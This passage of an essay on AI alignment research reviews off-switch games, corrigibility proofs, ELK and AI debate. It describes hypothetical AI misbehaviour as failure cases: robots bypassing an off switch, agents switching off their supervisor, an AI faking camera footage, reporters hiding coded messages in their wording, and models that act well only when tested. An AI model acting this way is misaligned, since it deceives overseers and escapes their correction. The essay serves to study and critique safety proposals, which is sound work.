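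Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to irrational humans, but only one sentence to the assumption that the robot's starting beliefs were correct. They left errors in the robot's model to future work.

The game also assumes that the human knows enough to judge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

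| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. With version 1.0 the human should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. With version 2.0 she should agree. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about the version 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass the off switch for her benefit. A robot with bad goals might do the same, and she could have trouble telling which one she has.

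The fixed utility function U that the robot is trying to learn may not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure, which would rule out a true U if Berlin was right.

### Repairs

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) try to make robots better at understanding people. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B. For shape A, the only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good.

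Suppose the robot starts with probability b that the goal is A. If it takes the person's moves at face value, a block at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts at 20% therefore ends up at 33%, still expects B, and finishes B. A block on top also leads it to finish B. So whenever b is below one third, the robot builds B whatever the person does, even if the goal is A.

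The repaired robot treats each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. This works whatever the robot believed at first, as long as it hadn't ruled A out. However, the proof assumes a perfectly rational person, a known list of goals, and a task in which each goal has its own signal that can be sent without any loss. The same repair would not help Carey's faulty robot, which misjudges the value of the goals on its list.

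*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in itself. The agent gets separate rewards for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The reward for waiting is large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by acting without permission, so it waits even if the human is irrational. Nayebi also proves that a perfectly obedient agent can still do harm on average. To show that his agent benefits people, he has to assume that the human always switches it off when that would be better.

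For agents that act over many steps, the proof has another condition, which the paper's summary does not mention. Let γ be the value that the agent places on a reward one step away, relative to the same reward now. The proof needs each of three safety margins to be greater than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights on the five rewards, with the task's weight multiplied by the most the task can pay. The smallest margin is less than w, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. W is more than 4w, because three of the other weights are larger than w. The condition therefore requires

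w > 8wγ/(1 − γ),

which is possible only if γ is less than 1/9. Larger weights don't help, because w cancels. An agent that discounts the future this steeply would be a poor choice for a job that takes all day.

### Five kinds of hidden assumption

The off-switch papers contain examples of five assumptions that are worth looking for in any alignment sketch.

1. *The original problem under a new name.* The off-switch game starts with a robot that already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an AI "a difficult open problem", and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept shutdown. A useful test is to remove everything else from a plan and ask whether one component would solve the problem alone. In Leike's outline, "training techniques that make a system fully aligned" would come close.

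2. *A reliable human judge.* Many plans depend on a person who approves or rates what the AI does. She can be wrong because she is careless, or because the AI knows things she doesn't. In AI debate, where two systems argue in front of a human judge, the problem turned out to be arguments with flaws that nobody could find.

3. *Behaviour that carries over to new conditions.* Nayebi's proof allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but it limits the largest error in any possible situation, and developers can only measure errors in situations they have tried. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a simple example of how conditions can change. It simulates a learning agent, the "child", that earns a reward for caring and another for its own activities. When the reward for caring falls below about 82% of the other reward, the child does better by switching off its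 supervisor, the "mother". A fixed reward for caring could therefore work at first and fail once the agent has more to gain elsewhere.

4. *Ignored cost.* Asking is free in the off-switch game. When Rob was 90% sure about the hotel, asking gained only 0.5, so if the interruption cost Alice 1, Rob would book without asking. Uncertainty has a cost too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than it needs to be is less useful, especially if it has many options.

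5. *A weaker definition of success.* Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a method that trains agents to have no preference between a long life and a short one. The method's developers score an agent by how many coins it collects compared with the most it could have collected in the same time. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short game or ten in a long one. An agent that picks the length at random collects 5.5 coins on average and still scores 100%. The developers acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

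Finding one of these assumptions doesn't refute a plan, because the assumption may be true. Alice probably knows whether she wants the hotel. Cryptographers also rely on security proofs with assumptions that can fail, and the proofs are still useful. The danger is that people repeat the conclusion without the conditions, and "an uncertain robot defers to a rational human whose preferences it has modelled correctly" becomes "uncertainty solves the off-switch problem".

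### Moving the difficulty

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, made a broader complaint. He reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most of them avoided the hard part of alignment or moved it somewhere else. He calls the hard part the *sharp left turn*. He expects AI systems to become capable in many new areas quite suddenly, without their alignment carrying over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't stop them from inventing birth control once they were clever enough.

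One of the plans was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares asked how developers would make a system truthful and keep it truthful after the turn. He thinks nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible. An honest answer is much harder to define than diamond, which is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. On this view, making the system truthful is another version of the problem the plan was meant to solve.

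Another plan was to divide the work among many narrow AI services. Soares replied that either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would be capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem.

Soares wrote much of this criticism as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and most of the researchers hadn't checked them. A co-author of the paper on truthful AI responded that the paper had never claimed to avoid the central difficulties, and had predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of them. To that extent, Soares was criticising a stronger claim than the paper made.

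Paul Christiano objected that Soares's account of the difficulty was itself too vague. He wanted concrete cases in which the difficulty makes a particular method fail, described clearly enough that Soares would have to change his mind if they turned out differently. Another commenter asked whether steady, predictable improvement in how models learn from their instructions would count against a sharp left turn. Soares had already written that he didn't expect much more evidence before the turn itself, so his forecast is very hard to test in time. One of the researchers he had criticised gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%, which is still high for a disaster.

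A reasonable answer to Christiano is that if the hardest part of a problem is working out how to state it, researchers who work only on difficulties they can already state will never reach that part. But that doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular vague worry points to a real difficulty.

Soares's complaint is strongest where it doesn't depend on his prediction that alignment will suddenly fail to carry over, which needs a separate argument. "How would you make the system truthful?" is a fair question even if AI improves smoothly, and anyone can check whether a plan answers it.

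Arguments that alignment is difficult can hide assumptions too. Thorstad examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that would have led it to behave well in training. Then, for every goal that favours shutting down in the new situation, many equally likely goals favour carrying on, so the agent will probably resist shutdown.

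Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models learn general lessons. A model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included none. He makes a similar point about the step from imperfect alignment to catastrophe when he says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". This is a good reply to the theorem, but it is less reassuring about the change that worries Soares, which would be much bigger than the difference between two kinds of snake.

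## What was learned by proposing solutions and trying to break them?

Paul Christiano, who asked Soares for concrete cases in which a method fails, regularly produces such cases against his own ideas. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might align an AI and looking for a failure story, a plausible account of how the algorithm could go wrong. He worries most about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

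Christiano wants an algorithm that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn, so he rejects one as soon as he finds a story of how it could fail that fits everything he knows about the world, even if the story is unlikely. He also rejects algorithms that wouldn't be competitive. This standard is very high, but he thinks it can speed up the work, since inventing one story is often easier than finding out how a system would really behave.

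His first example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that it expects them to rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show fake footage that looks better than anything the AI could really achieve.

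The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences they have missed. In Christiano's failure story, the AI learned how the world works through a search too large to split into pieces that assistants could handle. People must then either ignore what the AI learned, and fall behind competitors who use it, or trust plans they can't check.

A third proposal searches only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined that the search might settle on a model that predicts everything by simulating atoms. Nothing would lead the search to add the everyday facts that people need, because those facts wouldn't improve the predictions. He then noticed that this scenario was impossible, since the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a less detailed, still alien model would cause the same trouble without the contradiction.

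If Christiano can't find a failure story, he adds detail to the algorithm, because a more concrete algorithm is easier to break. If he still can't find one for an exact version, it is time to build it and see how it works. When every algorithm has a failure story and he has no new ideas, he rechecks the stories for contradictions. Sometimes he adopts an explicit assumption about the world that rules a story out. If he can't rule the stories out, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

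A vague proposal may have no known failure story simply because it has too little detail to attack. Surviving criticism is therefore much more reassuring when a proposal is precise.

### A 25–50% chance of what?

Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. One reason was that the project had seemed almost hopeless to him ten years earlier, and since then he had moved from indirect normativity to ideas that looked practical for real networks. He also thought that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why none exists. Modern machine learning is largely based on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, and he thought alignment might be similar. Finally, he hadn't yet seen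 a good reason to think it was impossible.

He called all this "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and said it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One reason he gave for doubt was that theorists usually work on exactly stated problems, and nobody has an exact definition of a plausible failure story.

The estimate covers much less than solving alignment. A strategy with no known failure story could still have an unknown one, and Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety. At best he expected some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break the strategy. Engineers would then have to write the code, collect the data and measure the costs. A theoretical argument might show that the safe method costs only a limited amount more than the unsafe one, but developers would care whether it cost 1.01 times as much or 101 times. Christiano expected the practical work to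 be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work, even if the theory produced a really good algorithm. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only the practical work would matter.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that applied his method to a single problem, known as ELK. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

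Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences, and a part of it called the predictor predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People approve the sequences that seem to leave the diamond safe. But many sequences are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the sequence without understanding it.

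The obvious first proposal is to add a reporter, a second part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest on hard ones. This might work, but Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would both do perfectly in training. The *direct translator* works out what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

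| | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden by a faked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? (direct translator) | Yes | No | No |
| Is the diamond there? (human simulator) | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contains only the first two columns, and the reporters differ only in the third. Human error makes matters worse because it leads training to favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 videos, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000.

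A second proposal is to break the tie by preferring the simpler reporter. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator has to convert one into the other. That is easy for a diamond, but the predictor's model of the world could be enormous and strange, and the translation could be correspondingly complicated. A person's model of the world is smaller, so a reporter that imitates the person could be simpler than the direct translator, and a preference for simplicity would then select the wrong reporter.

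A third proposal is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a perfect fake picture hides its absence. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state to choose at random among stories a person would find believable. Its answers would vary a great deal without depending on what happened to the diamond.

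### What the prizes rewarded

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for better ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. A proposed training method would earn at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new counterexample could break it. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

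The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches that it had also considered.

Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. They hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. ARC pointed out that a reporter could instead hide a code in its wording, for example by using "the diamond is there" for 0 and "the diamond's there" for 1. This trick is nearly always available, so ARC gave only an honourable mention, not a prize, to proposals that the trick defeated.

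Some entrants blocked the trick by restricting the wording and requiring a reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then needed a more elaborate counterexample, in which the reporter puts its code into answers about facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions could encode any of about a million messages. Even with questions about the moon excluded, which is easy to do, a plausible theft leaves plenty of uncertain details nearby. This counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so the proposals that forced ARC to use it won prizes.

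Another family of proposals penalised reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. In one example, a series of robbers each put up a screen showing a fake picture of the diamond, each robber twice as fast as the last. Eventually one of them gets the screen up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", even though the theft is almost identical to the one before, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would barely change the predictor's internal state but would reverse the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could jump as well.

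ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families like these, based on which counterexamples broke them. It admitted it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge.

### A hard problem or a shared flaw?

The contest's 197 attempts produced only a handful of findings because they weren't independent, so the number that failed doesn't show that the problem is extremely hard. In at least five of ARC's families, the counterexample depends on the assumption that imitating a human's beliefs is much simpler and faster for a network than translating the predictor's knowledge. If that assumption is false for the networks people actually train, many of the broken proposals might work after all. If it is true, one idea for getting around it might fix many of them.

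The convergence is still some evidence that the problem is hard. If dozens of clever people have the same few ideas, those are probably the easy ideas, and none of them was enough. Mark Xu, one of the ELK report's authors, drew roughly this conclusion in a comment on the results. After about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found anything like a fundamental obstruction. Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at maybe one third.

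Another commenter thought the worst-case standard was the mistake. Many different models fit the same training data, so developers need to assume something about a model's structure to choose the right one. A method that has to work for every possible model can't rely on such an assumption. This seems to me the most serious reason not to read too much into the broken proposals.

In ARC's game, the player trying to break a proposal decides how the network works after the other player has committed to a training method. A proposal can therefore lose the game and still work on every network anyone ever builds.

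A proposal may also survive only because few people have tried to break it, or because they all looked for the same kind of flaw. Christiano's third failure story collapsed in a contradiction and then came back in a different form, so someone who had stopped at the contradiction would have thought the proposal was safe. A long search by critics with varied backgrounds would be much better evidence than a short one by the proposal's supporters.

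### Failure stories that no real network would produce

ELK's counterexamples usually assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are far messier, but they still require a training method to work if the predictor does use a Bayes net, however unlikely that is.

One consistent story of how a method could fail refutes the claim that the method works whatever a network learns, but it may be very weak evidence against the claim that the method will work on next year's models. ARC acknowledged that its bad cases "may or may not come up in practice".

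Christiano argues that the simple cases matter anyway. He expects powerful networks to include steps that resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence, among many other things. He doubts that a method that fails on those steps alone will work when they are part of something messier, and he knows of no alignment method that works *because* a network is complicated. Messiness makes it more likely that some part of a network is easy to understand, but less likely that every part is. This is a persuasive reason to study toy cases first, but it doesn't show that training a real network would actually produce the human simulator.

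Experiments on real models have not removed the worry. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including training on easy cases in the hope that the models would behave well on hard ones. They built datasets around three realistic difficulties, and no technique did reliably well on all three. This is weaker evidence than catching a model imitating its raters' false beliefs, but it comes from real models rather than an imaginary Bayes net.

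### The bridge that wouldn't fall over

In the comments on Christiano's 2021 post, Yudkowsky objected to its description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid. He replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that avoiding it would take technology that doesn't exist. He wanted a method concrete enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to write a skeleton of the code, and he didn't accept a plan for research that might find such a method as a substitute.

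Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He compared misalignment to unzipping a malicious file that makes the computer send every keystroke to a stranger. Software may well allow this without precautions, but he argued that careful programmers should be able to rule it out because it is so different from what anyone wants. Most of his optimism didn't depend on new alignment technology, which he thought might remove 25–50% of the risk. He put more weight on the chance that improvised methods would keep working until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

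Another commenter then said that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Yudkowsky answered that the bet is only safe because somebody can "sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall over", and that nobody could yet do the same for AI. In a reply to someone else, Christiano wrote that if you asked him whether people should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" He has a different intuition about code. If he wrote a program and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would think he had made an avoidable mistake.

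Yudkowsky is right about the bet. People trust new bridges because engineers have built many that stood, whereas Christiano had a failure story for each of the three algorithms in his post. But a failure story shows only that an algorithm could fail under some conditions. Christiano thought the story about hacked cameras would probably come true eventually, though he called it far from certain and said it might take a long time. His examples support Yudkowsky's claim that nobody had a design they could trust, but they don't show how much the existing designs could handle before failing.

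### ARC since the contest

The ELK report had predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to look for cases in which the model predicts a reassuring picture for an unusual reason. If the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it, a plan in which it shows one for some other reason should raise an alarm.

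That approach has stalled. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of its agenda, that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The approach is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on understanding why networks perform well at all.

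ARC now focuses on estimating how a network will behave by analysing its internal calculations. The usual alternative is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures, which works badly for rare disasters. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding none. A deceptive model might also behave well because it is being tested.

The researcher explains the difference with a problem about numbers. Suppose you want to know whether numbers below 2^30, or about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You check 1,000 at random and find that 520 have an even number and 480 have an odd number. Ordinary sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates a surplus of 4%. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a reason to expect an even split and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, so it estimates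 a surplus of only 40 in a billion. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate can be terrible, so the method needs a way to discover and use whatever structure the assumption missed.

For some networks with random weights, ARC has estimators that beat sampling. Trained networks are harder because training fills them with structure, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to use that structure in even one non-trivial case. ARC is still proposing methods here and looking for ways they could fail. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's fix is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

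Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations will be practical. In the comments, he acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. That estimate isn't directly comparable with his 2021 estimate of 25–50%, because the new goal requires methods that work on trained models, while the old one required only a proposal nobody could break.

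Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks these improvised methods will probably keep working until then, but warns that developers may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. ARC's work is meant as a backup in case the methods themselves fail. The plan should be testable soon, unlike Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn. If it is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

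## What happened when one sketch, AI debate, was worked out in full?

Christiano also co-wrote one of the few alignment proposals that researchers have developed from a sketch into exact theorems. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and the judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against copies of themselves. The hope is that an equally capable opponent will expose a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

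For example, suppose one system writes a large change to a computer program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the calculation step by step, and the reviewer objects to a single step, which relies on someone else's code. The writer quotes the manual for that code, and the reviewer replies that the manual describes a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, rather than understand the whole program.

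### Perfect debaters

Chess shows why debate might work for very hard questions. To find out whether White can force a win from some position, Shannon's perfect machine would have to examine every line of play, which is more than anyone could ever check. In a debate, one system can play White and the other Black while the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins that game exactly when White can force a win, so the judge gets the right answer from that one game.

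Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer any question in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem applies to perfect debaters, which have unlimited computing power. If two ordinary players take over the chess position, the result may only show which of them is better at chess. So in 2018, debate was a solution at level 2. It was a good answer to anyone who thought that a weak judge could never supervise much stronger systems, even in principle, but it was very little evidence about systems that people could build. *AI safety via debate* included only one experiment, a basic one with images of handwritten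 digits, and warned that training could be unsafe even if it eventually led to aligned strategies.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates about physics questions in which people played every role. Judges had to get full marks on a critical reasoning test but get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

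Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and most of these had a remedy. Some made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is a prime number. It isn't, because it equals 83 × 97, but the dishonest debater says that it is and offers three claims in support:

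- 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 30;
- it has no factor from 31 to 60;
- it has no factor from 61 to 89.

If all three were true, 8,051 would be prime, since any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. The third claim is false, and an honest debater can soon show this by finding the factor 83.

Now suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two huge primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number has factors, but doesn't find them. Both debaters therefore know that one of the three claims is false, but neither can tell which, so the honest debater can only guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into three smaller ranges, and the honest debater has to guess again. If each range is equally likely to contain the factor, the chance that all of the first 20 guesses are right is about one in 3.5 billion, and the remaining range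 is still far too large to search.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the Miller–Rabin test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, which is what the honest debater has been saying about the three claims. The judge hears two long arguments in which almost every step anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find. But they also had a recipe for other subjects. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater chooses a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If each claim is defended in the same way, using new statements, after ten rounds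 there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. An honest debater can say only that each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

They found they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two that they wrote out had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument expanded. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. An experienced physicist might feel that the dishonest approach was needlessly messy, but would find this hard to justify to a layperson.

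This was a small study, and Barnes said in the comments that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, it should have lowered a reader's confidence in debate a good deal. The 2018 theorem avoided the problem only by assuming a debater with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong.

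### Writing out every step

The next theorem took the first of these routes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system with realistic computing power can win, even against an opponent with exponentially more. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the human checks that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

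A flaw can't be hidden in such a debate, but somebody has to write out the whole argument. In the code-review example, the writer would have to explain how and why every line works before the reviewer asked anything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that a short piece of AI reasoning can become impossibly long when the AI has to spell it out for a human. For example, if the length grows with the cube of the number of steps, 1,000 steps become a billion.

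The 2023 result should have restored some confidence, because it replaced perfect debaters with ones that could exist. But it covered a smaller class of questions, and it gave up the debaters' ability to skip nearly all of the argument, which had made debate attractive.

### Odds instead of flaws

The same three researchers then tried the route through robust arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave the two systems different jobs:

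1. The *prover* answers the question and breaks its answer into parts.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that part into smaller parts, and the two systems repeat the process until a part is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger. No human is involved until the last round. The rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts, so an estimator that contradicts itself loses points. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge.

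This removes most of what a prover can gain from an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false and doesn't have to find the bad one. The prover will most likely pick a true part, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the error falls to 1 point in the next round and to one in a million after six rounds, which leaves the prover almost nothing to gain.

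Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness and completeness results for the game. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover does badly on average against a suitable estimator, which needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can earn a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. To do so, it has to know the answer to every part of its argument, and the argument has to be stable.

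### Stable and unstable arguments

Stability is meant to stop the estimator from cheating. Suppose an honest prover gives a correct proof in 99 steps, and the estimator claims that exactly one step is wrong but that it can't tell which. It then gives each step a 99% chance of being correct, which is only 1 percentage point from the truth, so the prover has very little to gain by objecting to any one step. But a proof with one wrong step fails, so the estimator has lowered the probability that the whole proof works from 100% to 0%.

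A number ρ (rho) measures how much an argument magnifies small errors. If the estimator's probability for every part is off by at most 1 percentage point, its probability for the conclusion can be off by at most ρ points. Suppose people accept that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it. The table compares a comfortable majority and a bare majority with the 99-step proof.

| Argument | False parts needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false part | ρ |
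|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of the 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of the 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof must be correct | 1 of the 99 | 1% | 99 |

The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times it has to split a claim. With three splits, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and about 1/6,000,000 if ρ is 50. It would be very difficult to train a model on such a small reward.

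Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If a true argument is unstable, the prover may fail to win with it, but false arguments don't start winning. This is a sensible way to fail, but it means the method avoids the problem Barnes and Christiano raised, of how to tell a long, delicate and honest argument from a dishonest imitation, rather than solving it. Prover-estimator debate can't reliably reward either kind of argument. This matters because many mathematical proofs are long and delicate.

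Gathering more evidence can make an argument stable. If nine independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. But if all nine got their story from the same newspaper, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often. A prover that relies on this kind of voting needs independent evidence, and the rules of the debate include no check for independence. Safety here does depend on assuming the evidence is independent, and somebody has to establish that by other means.

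### An error in the definition

The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. In the acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also thank Lean, a proof-checking program, for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the argument.

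The error is only a small reason to doubt the corrected theorem, since the basic idea of the debate survived and more people have now examined the proof, but it is a better reason to be careful with sketches. The mistake came from turning an informal idea, that an argument shouldn't depend on tiny changes, into an exact condition, which is a step sketches usually leave out. Three specialists got that step wrong in a full-length paper, so the lack of visible mistakes in a one-page proposal is weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

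*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler and stronger method. The prover splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The second debater, here a critic, calculates ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

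In the example with 66 favourable studies, the critic would pick one of the 66. If most of the 99 studies don't support the drug, the prover must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so the critic has at least a 26% chance of picking one of those. In a debate with d rounds, the chance of exposing a dishonest prover is at least 1/ρ^d, which is one in 1,024 if ρ is 4 and there are five rounds. Because an honest prover never loses, a single loss in repeated debates is enough to expose a dishonest one. About 7,000 debates would produce such a loss with 99.9% probability, while the full argument, with 99 parts at every split, would have 9.5 billion end points to check.

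The 2025 theorem held on average over many questions, and different dishonest provers might require different estimators. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

They also proved a limit. If a debate method can question the human judge but has no information about how the judge reaches answers, the number of questions it needs to check a given argument reliably grows at least as fast as ρ^d. With ρ at 50 and five rounds, ρ^d is more than 300 million. A more stable argument for the same conclusion might avoid this problem, as might a useful assumption about human judgment, but better debate rules alone will not. The theorem makes precise much of what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. It should make a reader more confident about using debate for stable arguments and less hopeful about using it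 for unstable ones.

### Debates with real models and real people

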